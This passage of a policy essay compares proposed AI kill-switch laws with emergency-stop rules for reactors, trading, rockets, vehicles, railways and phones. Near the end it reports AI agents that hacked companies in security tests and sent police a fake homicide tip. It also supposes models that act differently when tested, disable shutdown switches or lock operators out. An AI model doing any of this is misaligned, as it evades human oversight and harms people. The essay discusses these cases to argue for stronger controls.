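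Reactor manufacturers thought the proposed changes cost too much for such an unlikely event. In June 1980, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, 76 of a reactor's 185 control rods failed to insert fully. The following year the NRC published two rival drafts of a rule and a third from the electricity companies. Most of the 39 responses favoured the companies' version or no rule, according to a letter from the NRC (1983) to Senator Joseph Biden.

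On 22 February 1983, Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey lost its only operating feedwater pump while running at low power. The protection system sent a signal to trip (shut down) the reactor, but neither of the two breakers opened. An operator happened to trip the reactor by hand 3.6 seconds later, and nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. The plant's computer had printed the sequence of events, but no procedure required anyone to study the timing. Managers allowed a restart the next day, and the reactor ran without a dependable automatic trip until 25 February, when both breakers failed again. This time the operators took about 24 seconds to trip it by hand.

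The public was in no serious danger, because the reactor was at only 12% power the second time. If it had lost all its feedwater at full power, the operators would have had about 90 seconds to trip it before the pressure rose too high for engineers to rely on emergency cooling.

The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* explains that poor maintenance had worn out the part that should have opened each breaker. Staff had wrongly classified work on the breakers as unrelated to safety, and the company said it had not known about the manufacturer's 1974 maintenance advice. The NRC proposed an $850,000 penalty. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not share his colleagues' confidence that they had found the underlying causes.

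Redundancy did not help at Salem because both breakers had the same part and the same poor maintenance. The manual control provided diversity by also activating a second device, which opened the breakers in a different way. The NRC then required plants with similar breakers to connect the automatic signal to that second device too. All plants had to test their different trip methods separately and have a programme for reviewing every unplanned shutdown before restarting.

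The new rule was about 95% complete at the time of the Salem incident. In July 1983, NRC staff sent the commissioners a final version for approval, Dircks's *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (1983). The NRC issued the rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984. Because nobody could establish how often a trip would fail, the commission required equipment that would work if a trip failed.

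Some reactors had to add a second, independent trip system. Boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American types, also need a system that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons. Its effect must at least equal that of 86 gallons a minute of a 13% solution in a vessel 251 inches across, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. A company can use a different flow or concentration, and an inspector can calculate whether the result meets the requirement. The AI bills contain no comparable requirement.

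In its 2003 review, the NRC judged that the rule had worked at reasonable cost. No American reactor's protection system had failed completely since 1984. Automatic trips had also fallen from about four per reactor a year in 1983 to one every two years, which by itself cut the risk by nearly 90%. The commission had recommended that reduction but had not required it, so the rule accounts for only part of the improvement. The argument over probabilities never ended, and the estimates in the review still differed by a factor of about 30.

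In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria in their licence applications, without a separate exemption, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency's regulations had "not kept pace with new technologies".

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading resembles AI more closely than machinery or reactors do, because an emergency stop has to halt software running on many computers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers that connect directly to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify compliance. The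 rule does not explicitly require a kill switch.

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched that program on, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

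When the market opened on 1 August, the old program started. It could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with billions of dollars in unintended stock positions and eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before trading began, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up, but the screen was not connected to the order system and could not be used to stop it. Knight had no procedure for halting the servers, and its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from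 the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too, according to the SEC order.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule. Knight had lost that much about every 70 seconds during the failure, so a larger fine could hardly have given it a stronger reason to stop. It lacked a procedure for halting the servers before anyone understood the fault. A rule that requires a shutdown capability should therefore also require the company to name a person who can use it without first diagnosing the fault.

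The European Union later required a kill function explicitly. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to be able to cancel some or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that they can cancel some and leave the rest. The European Securities and Markets Authority, ESMA (2017), explained that firms do not have to build a single button for everything.

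The same regulation requires firms to test every year that their controls, including the kill function, still work at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. An AI rule could copy this requirement almost directly to cover what a drill on a dummy model leaves untested.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function too. An exchange can use it to cancel a firm's orders at the firm's request if the firm is technically unable to cancel them itself, or after suspending the firm. Cloud companies could have a similar duty when a developer loses control of its AI systems.

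Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm may still hold shares that could fall in value. Cancellation alone would not have saved Knight, because its servers would have kept sending new orders. These EU regulatory technical standards are binding law, despite their name. They began to apply in January 2018, on the same day as the 2014 directive they support, so firms had the detailed rules as soon as the duty took effect.

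### Destroying a rocket in flight

A flight termination system ends the powered flight of a rocket that veers off course, usually by setting off explosives that break open the tanks. The debris still falls, so safety depends as much on planners working out in advance where it could land, and on ships and aircraft staying out of that area, as on the explosives.

Traditionally, a safety officer at the launch site radios the command to destroy a rocket. At US government ranges, that officer works for the range, so the company that would lose the rocket does not make the decision. On many newer rockets, an onboard computer compares the rocket's position and speed with limits set before launch and ends the flight without human input if the rocket exceeds them. Vermeer of RAND expects AI companies to be reluctant to use a shutdown switch, and both arrangements address that kind of reluctance.

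The Federal Aviation Administration's Part 450 rules, adopted in 2020, match the required reliability to the danger. The strictest level applies if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 public casualties on average. The onboard part of the system and any part on the ground must then each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. To show this by testing alone, a company would need 2,995 successes in a row. Engineers instead combine calculations with duplicate receivers and batteries, test samples in harsher conditions than they expect in flight, and check the installed system before launch. The US military test ranges set out much of the detail in their RCC 319 standard.

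Ranges had developed these practices over several decades before the FAA wrote many of them into its rules for commercial launches in 2006. Even so, the systems can behave in ways their designers did not expect. In April 2023 SpaceX's first complete Starship lost control, and its onboard system issued the destruct command. SpaceX reported that all the detonators fired as expected but that the rocket broke up only after an unanticipated delay, which Elon Musk put at about 40 seconds. Checking only that the command was issued would not have revealed this problem. The company strengthened the system and qualified it again before the next flight.

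### What an AI rule could borrow

| Field | Legal text | Technical detail | Safe state | Test | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, EU | Machinery Directive | ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 | At rest, with no new hazard | Manufacturer checks the stop before sale | Law in 1989, EN 418 in 1992 |
| Reactors, US | General Design Criteria; 10 CFR 50.62 | IEEE 279 and IEEE 603 | Rods inserted and fuel cooled | Tests during operation; review after unplanned trips | Criteria and IEEE 279 in 1971; rule on failed trips in 1984 |
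| Trading, US | Rule 15c3-5 | Left mostly to firms | Erroneous orders blocked | Regular review and executive certification | Law in 2010 |
| Trading, EU | 2014 directive | Regulations 2017/584 and 2017/589 | Orders cancelled; completed trades remain | Annual test at twice peak volume | Law and detail applied together in 2018 |
| Rockets, US | FAA Part 450 | RCC 319 | Debris falls in a cleared area | Component tests and checks before launch | Range practice first; FAA rules in 2006 and 2020 |

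Reactors keep their protection systems separate from their ordinary controls, and this separation also suits AI systems. An AI agent that writes a company's internal software should not be able to edit the scripts that would shut it down, and the logs should show which control stopped it. At Salem, a successful manual trip hid the failure of the automatic one. A developer could likewise miss the failure of an automatic shutdown if an engineer killed the model's processes by hand at the same moment.

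Diversity also applies to AI systems. If a bug made a developer's shutdown script fail on every cloud it uses, each cloud company could still cut off the developer's account. This would take more work, because somebody would have to maintain and test both methods.

An AI system can be much harder to locate than a reactor, which stays where it was built, or a rocket, which has a known number of parts. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, its two boosters flew on, and the range safety officer could destroy them because each carried its own explosive charges. A developer has no comparable way to disable a stolen copy of its model's weights. Even copies under the developer's control can be hard to track. Knight had only eight servers to update and still missed one, while a frontier model may run as thousands of instances.

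AI faults are also less well understood. Analysts had years of records on reactor trips and still could not agree on a failure rate. Frontier developers have much less data, and they replace their models every few months. Unlike a circuit breaker, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently. A reliability requirement such as 0.999 at 95% confidence would therefore make sense for the gateways and the software that kills instances, provided the model cannot interfere with them, but it would make little sense for the model's own willingness to stop.

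## Safety mandates that came before the technology was ready

Factories and rocket ranges used emergency stops for decades before anyone wrote detailed rules for them. Frontier AI developers appear to have published no timed test of a complete shutdown, so a shutdown law passed now would come much earlier in the technology's life than those rules did. Opponents of early mandates warn that such laws lock in an immature design.

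Four American transport mandates, on truck brakes, seat belts, trains and drunk driving, are good tests of that warning. Two other mandates, on railway couplers and stolen phones, went better. This section covers these six because they resemble a shutdown duty in some way, so they can't show how often early mandates succeed.

A mandate can go wrong because companies comply late, the required equipment doesn't work, or the public rejects equipment that does. These problems are different from lock-in, which occurs only when a rule keeps a worse design in use after a better one becomes available.

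### Truck brakes

In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles sold in the United States, proposed Standard 121 for trucks, buses and trailers with air brakes. It would have required a truck travelling at 60 miles an hour to stop within 217 feet on a dry road, stay inside a 12-foot lane, and not lock any wheel "more than momentarily". A locked wheel slides, which can make a tractor-trailer jackknife, or fold in the middle.

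This was a functional requirement, with the kind of measure that the AI bills lack. Such a requirement leaves the method open only if engineers have more than one method that works. Most manufacturers knew only one, which was to fit stronger brakes, especially at the front, and an antilock system, a small computer that senses when a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake. NHTSA denied that the standard required antilock, but in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that in practice it did.

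NHTSA had some reason to think the technology was ready. Some cars and aircraft already had antilock systems, and some trucks could easily stop in the required distance. The serious problems began with mass production. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. General Motors reported that similar trucks could differ by up to 20% in stopping distance, so to ensure that every truck passed, manufacturers fitted stronger brakes than most trucks needed. Radio interference made some antilock systems fail without warning, and the strong front brakes could then lock the wheels or pull the truck to one side.

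NHTSA postponed the standard several times, until January 1975 for trailers and March 1975 for trucks, and kept relaxing the limit on stopping distance. By March 1976 the limit was 293 feet, over a third longer than in the original proposal. The trucking company Consolidated Freightways found in a spot check that 65% of the antilock devices on its new trailers were malfunctioning, and General Motors found in its own check that 59% of systems were not working. The samples were small. Some drivers were disconnecting the warning lights, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices on its new buses. More than a year after the standard took effect, the agency admitted that it had done no compliance testing.

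In April 1978 the Ninth Circuit struck down Standard 121's stopping distances from 60 miles an hour and suspended its antilock requirement. The judges accepted that trucks needed better brakes but found the standard "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect". They also criticised NHTSA's measure of how slippery a test track was, which assumed a tyre that nobody made any more and whose original formula contained a mathematical error. The agency said it would allow a margin, but the court wanted formal criteria that manufacturers could rely on. An AI regulator that offered informal assurances about the meaning of "promptly" might meet the same objection. The rest of the standard stayed in force, as Levin explained to a trailer company on NHTSA's behalf in *FMVSS Interpretation* (1978).

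American manufacturers then stopped developing antilock systems for heavy trucks. One of them, A-C Sparkplug, had made about 180,000 units a year before the ruling and made about 500 in 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). Development continued in Europe, where by the late 1980s operators and manufacturers were reporting only one or two component failures a month per 1,000 vehicles. Several European countries began requiring antilock on new types of heavy truck in October 1991. NHTSA ran 200 American trucks with antilock for two years and recorded 19 component failures. It then required the technology again, from March 1997 for tractors and March 1998 for trailers.

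The second rule was closer to a design requirement than the first. NHTSA had concluded that relying on performance tests alone would be impractical, because they would have to cover dry, wet and icy roads at many speeds and loads. It therefore required an antilock system, which it defined by what the system must sense and control, and added one test for tractors, in which the driver brakes hard on a slippery curve at 30 miles an hour. Some commenters objected that this was a design standard, but the second rule worked better than the purely functional first one, partly because it did not force manufacturers to fit such strong front brakes.

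*The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (Allen, 2010) estimated from seven states' data that antilock brakes on the tractor reduced all police-reported crashes by only about 3%. Jackknifing fell sharply, but trucks hit animals, pedestrians and cyclists more often, and the 2% fall in fatal crashes was not statistically significant. The true effect may be larger, because some of the older trucks in the comparison already had antilock brakes and some of the newer ones probably had faulty systems.

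The first mandate failed, but it did not lock in the unreliable systems, since manufacturers abandoned them as soon as they could. It may have delayed good ones, but that is hard to establish because much of the American production that collapsed in 1978 probably existed only because of the mandate.

NHTSA could have started with a longer stopping distance and a trial fleet, roughly as it did the second time. When it shortened stopping distances in 2009, it also staggered the deadlines, giving common three-axle tractors (about 82% of the fleet) two years to comply and rarer types that might need more development four years, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*.

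### Cars that would not start

The seat-belt interlock was much simpler to build. From 15 August 1973, NHTSA required every 1974-model car to have a device that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts or pulled them out. The agency wanted airbags or other automatic protection and required the interlock as a stopgap when those were late. The rule was a design requirement, and the device generally did what NHTSA intended.

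But NHTSA had barely studied how drivers would react. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier study that the agency had funded, of people driving rental cars. They wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and about 50% with a buzzer and light, not a significant difference. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

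On the road, the seat belt interlock at first raised belt use more than the buzzer did. A 1975 study in six urban areas found 59% of drivers wearing belts in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and light. The rental study may have overstated the buzzer's effect, since people are less likely to disable a buzzer in a car they don't own. The interlock's advantage shrank as owners disconnected or bypassed it.

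Many drivers hated the interlock, which prevented them from even idling the engine without a belt. Congress received a flood of complaints and acted within 15 months of the requirement taking effect. The U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) stopped NHTSA from requiring interlocks or belt buzzers lasting more than eight seconds, or accepting either as a way to comply with a standard. NHTSA settled for a light and a chime of four to eight seconds. When researchers watched drivers leave a rental office at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of those with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

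This is the clearest lock-in among the six cases, but the rules that lasted were the ones made in reaction to the mandate. The eight-second limit on buzzers and the ban on accepting interlocks stayed in the U.S. Code until 2012, and NHTSA still may not require an interlock. In January 2025 the agency called its minimum for front-seat warnings outdated and required a sound that continues while the car is moving and the belt is unfastened (*NHTSA's Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems, Controls and Displays (2025)*). Manufacturers said they needed more time, and NHTSA's *Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved the deadline to September 2028, when the four-second legal minimum for the sound will have been in place for more than 53 years.

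The legal minimum stayed the same, but manufacturers chose to exceed it, and by 2022 the vast majority of new cars had front-seat belt warnings lasting at least 90 seconds. Front-seat belt use had reached about 92% by then, and the Transportation Research Board attributes much of the earlier increase to state laws and police enforcement.

NHTSA would probably have foreseen the backlash if it had run a trial with private owners, and a persistent reminder would have annoyed people less than a car that refused to start. If an automatic shutdown control for AI often stopped harmless work, it could provoke a similar reaction, and a legislature might then forbid regulators from requiring one.

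### Twelve years to automatic train control

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month Congress passed a law requiring positive train control, a system that automatically slows or stops a train when its crew is not operating it safely. Railways had until the end of 2015 to install it on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The law defined the system by what it had to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from speeding, entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch.

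Amtrak and some freight railways already had working or experimental systems, but American railways run trains on one another's tracks, and no system worked across all of them. ENR's *US Railroads Finally Meet Positive Train Control Install Mandate* reports that Congress gave the railways three more years in 2015, after they complained about the speed and cost of installing technology they said was not fully developed. Only four railways had finished by the end of 2018. Most of the rest met the conditions for extensions until the end of 2020.

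Interoperability was one of the slowest parts. In 2019 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified that only 38 of the 227 pairings of a track owner and a visiting railway had made their systems work together. The GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) found that old problems with software and suppliers had worsened as railways rushed to meet the final deadline. On 29 December 2020, two days before that deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that positive train control was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

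The railroad administration had estimated in 2010 that the system would cost roughly $10 billion to $13 billion over 20 years, about 20 times the value of the accidents it would prevent. Freight railways later put their own spending at more than $10 billion. The benefit is hard to measure because these accidents were already rare. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, counted more than 150 incidents in 50 years that some form of automatic control could have prevented, or about three a year. A few years with fewer accidents could also be the result of other improvements in rail safety.

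The delay led to deaths, though people sometimes overstate how many the industry would have prevented by meeting the original deadline. The February 2018 collision in South Carolina, which killed two Amtrak crew members, is a better example of the extension's effects than the Philadelphia derailment of May 2015, which killed eight people. Amtrak OIG's *Safety and Security* (2020) gives the derailment as an example of an accident that positive train control prevents, but it happened seven months before the original deadline.

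This mandate was late and expensive, but it worked. The safety board had recommended automatic train control since about 1970, but most railways had not installed it, and another decade without a deadline might have achieved little. Congress could have required the railways to agree first on how their systems would communicate, and set earlier deadlines for the most dangerous lines. An AI developer faces a smaller version of this compatibility problem when one shutdown command has to work on several companies' clouds.

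### Detecting drunk drivers

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, signed on 15 November 2021, gave NHTSA three years to write a rule on drunk and impaired driving. Crashes involving at least one driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023. The rule would set another functional requirement, that new cars have technology to detect an impaired driver or an illegal blood alcohol level and then prevent or limit driving. The technology would have to work accurately and "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the driver.

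NHTSA had not proposed a rule when the deadline passed in November 2024. That January, it had published *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, an advance notice, which agencies use to gather information before proposing a rule. A month after the deadline, NHTSA reported to Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) that it was still evaluating more than 18,000 comments. In February 2026, its next report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gave no date for a rule. The Act allows an extension of up to three years, which would end in November 2027.

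According to the 2026 report, no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. Accuracy was the main difficulty. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and a federal estimate for 2020 put episodes of alcohol-impaired driving at 127 million. If a system checked every trip and was right 99.9% of the time for both sober and drunk drivers, it would catch nearly all the drunk drivers but also stop about 227 million trips by sober drivers, almost two-thirds of all the trips it stopped. NHTSA expects millions to tens of millions of errors a year at that accuracy, but doesn't explain why its figure is lower. It knew of no technology with a claimed accuracy close to 99.9%.

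The agency also has to write a test that gives the same result every time. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production cars have suitable sensors to try it on. It also has not decided what a car should do if it detects that the driver is drunk while the car is moving, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

Opponents call this technology a "kill switch" too. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block its funding, according to Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide if You're Too Impaired to Drive*. Supporters, including Dingell and Lujan (2025) in *Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, have pressed NHTSA to move faster.

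So far, the rule has been delayed. Congress let NHTSA postpone it if the technology could not meet the ordinary legal tests for a vehicle standard, which include being practicable and objective. Standard 121 failed those tests in 1978, and they have now kept an unready device out of millions of cars. Five years after the Act, though, the mandate has not changed what manufacturers must build. It may have encouraged research, but NHTSA and the car industry had been developing alcohol sensors together since 2008.

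A more gradual law could have set an accuracy target, funded fleet trials, and allowed the first systems to warn drivers without stopping them. Safety ratings could also reward manufacturers that adopt the technology early. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to include features that address impaired driving in the criteria for its top award by 2030.

The comparison with AI depends on whether a law requires manual or automatic shutdown. Anyone can already switch off a car, but knowing when a car should switch itself off is an unsolved problem. Similarly, a company can stop most of a hosted model without a reliable detector of dangerous behaviour. An automatic trigger would need that detector, and because emergencies are a tiny share of what a model does, even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than real ones, as with the alcohol sensor.

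### Couplers that already existed

In the 1880s, workers on American railways joined freight cars by standing between them and guiding an iron link into place as the cars came together. Many lost fingers or hands, or were killed. Eli Janney had patented a coupler in 1873 that locked when two cars met, and in 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association, an industry body, adopted a coupler of his type as its standard. Trials in Iowa in 1886 and 1887 led George Westinghouse to improve his air brake until it could stop a long freight train smoothly. Both inventions worked, but most freight cars lacked them when Congress required them.

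The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required couplers that joined "automatically by impact" and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also required that enough cars in each train have power brakes for the driver to control the train's speed from the locomotive. The Act named neither Janney's coupler nor Westinghouse's brake. Couplers had to be at one exact height so that they would meet. Congress gave the American Railway Association 90 days to choose that height, and told the Interstate Commerce Commission to choose it if the association failed. The association chose 34½ inches for ordinary freight cars.

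That arrangement would be worth copying for AI. The legislature set the duty and left a technical choice to people who understood it, but it gave them a short deadline and had a regulator ready to take over.

Railways had until January 1898 to comply, and the commission extended this to August 1900. Coupling accidents injured about 11,000 workers a year in the early 1890s and fewer than 3,000 in 1902, although the workforce had grown. The Act was only part of the reason, since railways had begun to fit the new couplers before 1893 and some states had passed their own laws. But the deadline probably made the slower companies fit them too, and couplers protect workers much better when nearly every car has one.

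The law's wording still left unclear whether different types of automatic coupler had to work together. In August 1900 a brakeman named Johnson lost his hand while trying to join a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types did not connect with each other. An appeals court held that the railway had complied with the law. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), ruling that the couplers had to work together.

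North American freight trains still use descendants of Janney's coupler, which do not connect the brake hoses, so workers do that by hand. The design has lasted mainly because every car must couple with every other car, not because of the Act, whose wording would permit a better automatic coupler. European railways never had an equivalent law and still join most freight wagons by hand with a hook and a screw, so an inferior design can also persist without an early mandate.

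### A kill switch for stolen phones

California's Senate Bill 962, signed in August 2014, applied to smartphones made from July 2015 onward and sold in the state. Each phone had to include a lock, built in hardware, software or both, that could make its essential features unusable to a thief. The lock had to survive a factory reset, and the owner had to be able to reverse it. A locked phone had a simple safe state in which it could still call 911.

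People already had phones with this technology. Apple had introduced its Activation Lock in September 2013, and the main American phone companies had promised in April 2014 to offer anti-theft tools by July 2015. Companies could meet that promise with a tool that owners had to download themselves. The law required phones to prompt owners to turn on the lock during setup, which was probably its most useful addition.

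In February 2015, officials reported that thefts of iPhones had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced its lock. Smartphone thefts in London had halved. These figures suggest that the locks worked, though changes in policing may have helped. They are weak evidence about the law's effect, because the law did not apply to any new phone until July 2015 and never applied in London. Thefts in London later rose again, as gangs shipped phones abroad or broke them up for parts.

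Manufacturers met the deadline and have since changed their locks without needing an amendment. This success was easier than the others because a leading company already sold what legislators required.

### Comparing the six mandates

| Mandate | Functional or design rule | Maturity at enactment | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck brakes, Standard 121 | Functional, but antilock was the only practical method for most trucks | Worked in some vehicles; unreliable in mass production | 1975, after several postponements | Failure; partly struck down in 1978; antilock returned in 1997 |
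| Seat-belt interlock | Design | Simple and effective; hardly tested with private owners | August 1973 | Public rejection in 1974, then lock-in of a weak reminder |
| Positive train control | Functional | Working systems, but none that all railways could share | End of 2015 | Delay; complete in December 2020 |
| Impaired-driving technology | Functional | No accurate passive system in production | Final rule by November 2024 | Delay; no proposed rule by February 2026 |
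| Safety Appliance Act | Functional, with one dimension left to industry | Proven coupler and brake; industry standard for the coupler | January 1898 | Success after a delay to August 1900 |
| Smartphone theft law | Functional | Already on sale | July 2015 | Success, on time |

Five of the six rules specified a function and left the method open. These five include both successes and the only technical failure, so leaving the method open did not guarantee a good result. The technology's maturity seems to matter more. The couplers and phone locks had worked in ordinary use before the law required them, whereas the truck brakes had mostly worked in prototypes and small numbers. This pattern is only plausible, because there are so few cases and the industries are so different.

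A missed deadline is weak evidence that a mandate was a mistake. The Safety Appliance Act was more than two years late and positive train control was five years late, but both put equipment into service that many railways had been slow to buy. The truck standard did more harm when NHTSA enforced it on systems that were failing on the road than when the agency postponed it.

The parts of an AI shutdown differ in how ready the technology is. Closing the gateways to a hosted model is routine engineering, as phone locks were in 2014. Stopping every instance across several clouds is closer to positive train control, because the pieces exist but companies have to make them work together and prove that they do. An automatic trigger that can distinguish a dangerous agent from a merely unusual one is the least ready, like the alcohol sensor.

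## Whether to legislate now or wait for standards

Some parts of an AI shutdown are more ready to be required by law than others. But in the best-known debate about timing, two US senators treated shutdown as a single requirement that Congress should either pass at once or study first.

### Kennedy, Paul and the offer of a study

Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September. He called the bill imperfect but necessary, and said lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. A News reported that his worst case was a model that improved itself until people could no longer control it.

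Paul objected partly to the procedure. A bill that passes by unanimous consent can skip hearings and a recorded vote. The next day he said that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Antena 3's *Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur* reports that he had tried to amend the bill to create a group that would recommend AI safety policies to the Senate Commerce Committee.

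Paul was right about the procedure, because a hearing would probably have exposed the missing time limit and narrowed the bill's scope. But Kennedy had reason to distrust another study. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, met lawmakers and technology executives to sketch a plan for AI, and Fox News notes that Congress has passed no guardrails on AI development since. The senators could have combined their ideas by commissioning the study and passing a short duty that would take effect in a year unless Congress replaced it, so that a rule would apply even if Congress did nothing more.

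Kennedy also complained that his party had "no appetite" for AI regulation. That will matter less from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Some Republicans also support a kill switch. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky backed requiring one in October. Unless Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act in the next four weeks, the earliest it could legislate is 2027.

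### What a law would add to voluntary promises

According to Antena 3, Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that most AI companies can already stop their systems, but that lawmakers may need to require it. A law could still be useful because a company that can stop its model today may let that ability lapse as it adds cloud providers and products, and it can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A law would also cover developers that never made the promise.

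California's SB 53 already gives developers' published promises some legal force, but each developer chooses what to promise. In July 2025 a legislative committee proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut down a model they controlled, but not requiring them to have that ability (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Disclosure would burden developers very little and would identify those without a shutdown switch, but it would not show whether the others' switches worked.

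Some of the bill's supporters make a commercial argument that partly undermines the case for it. In a statement that the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu published with the bill, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that developers who can shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers. If he is right, companies would probably build good shutdown switches without a law. The best reply is that customers can't tell whether a switch works, so companies can win business with the claim alone. That reply supports testing switches more than it supports merely requiring them.

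Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows that legislators would face little initial opposition from the public, but it is weak evidence about timing, because few voters would have had a view on whether a law should come before a standard.

A duty can also create demand for the missing standard. Companies that face a fine want to know what counts as compliance, so they are more willing to send staff to the committee that writes the standard. The EU's AI Act partly supports this, since it led to a draft standard on human oversight, though the draft was late and legislators postponed the duty. But NIST, CISA and the NSA published their October practices without a shutdown law to prompt them. Legislators who want a standard would therefore do better to commission one, with money and a deadline, than to pass a duty and expect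 a standard to follow.

### If a serious incident comes first

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) says that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked other companies during security tests. In October, Anthropic reported that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a fake homicide tip, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). These cases show that agents already act in ways their developers did not intend. None was a catastrophe, and they provide little evidence about how often a much larger incident might happen or whether a kill switch would stop it.

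A better reason to legislate before a disaster is that legislators tend to write hurried laws after one. The month after the Los Angeles collision, Congress required positive train control by a deadline that the railways missed by five years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Reason, by contrast, reported concerns that their bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The draft is dated eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so they are unlikely to have written it in reaction to the incident, though the incident certainly helped them promote it.

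Waiting would also leave the government with the power it used in June. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for when to use it. A shutdown statute would help only if it also limited this existing power, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not limit it.

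### Requiring the wrong thing

Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, says that "no one actually knows" what a kill switch for a large language model would mean technically. He told KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026) that models run in many places, and that a model might disable a software switch that kept it from reaching its goal. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen conclude in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that good science fiction makes bad policy. They imagine a similar problem, in which an AI attacking air traffic control has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

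Bergen's objection is strong against any law that assumes a single shutdown button. It is weaker against a duty to stop every instance that a developer controls, because engineers know how to close a gateway, end a process and cut off a cloud account, although they have not shown that they can do all of this quickly. The risk that a model might interfere is a reason to require controls that the model cannot reach. In the password scenario, a developer could still ask the cloud company to cut the power or the network if their contract already provided for this.

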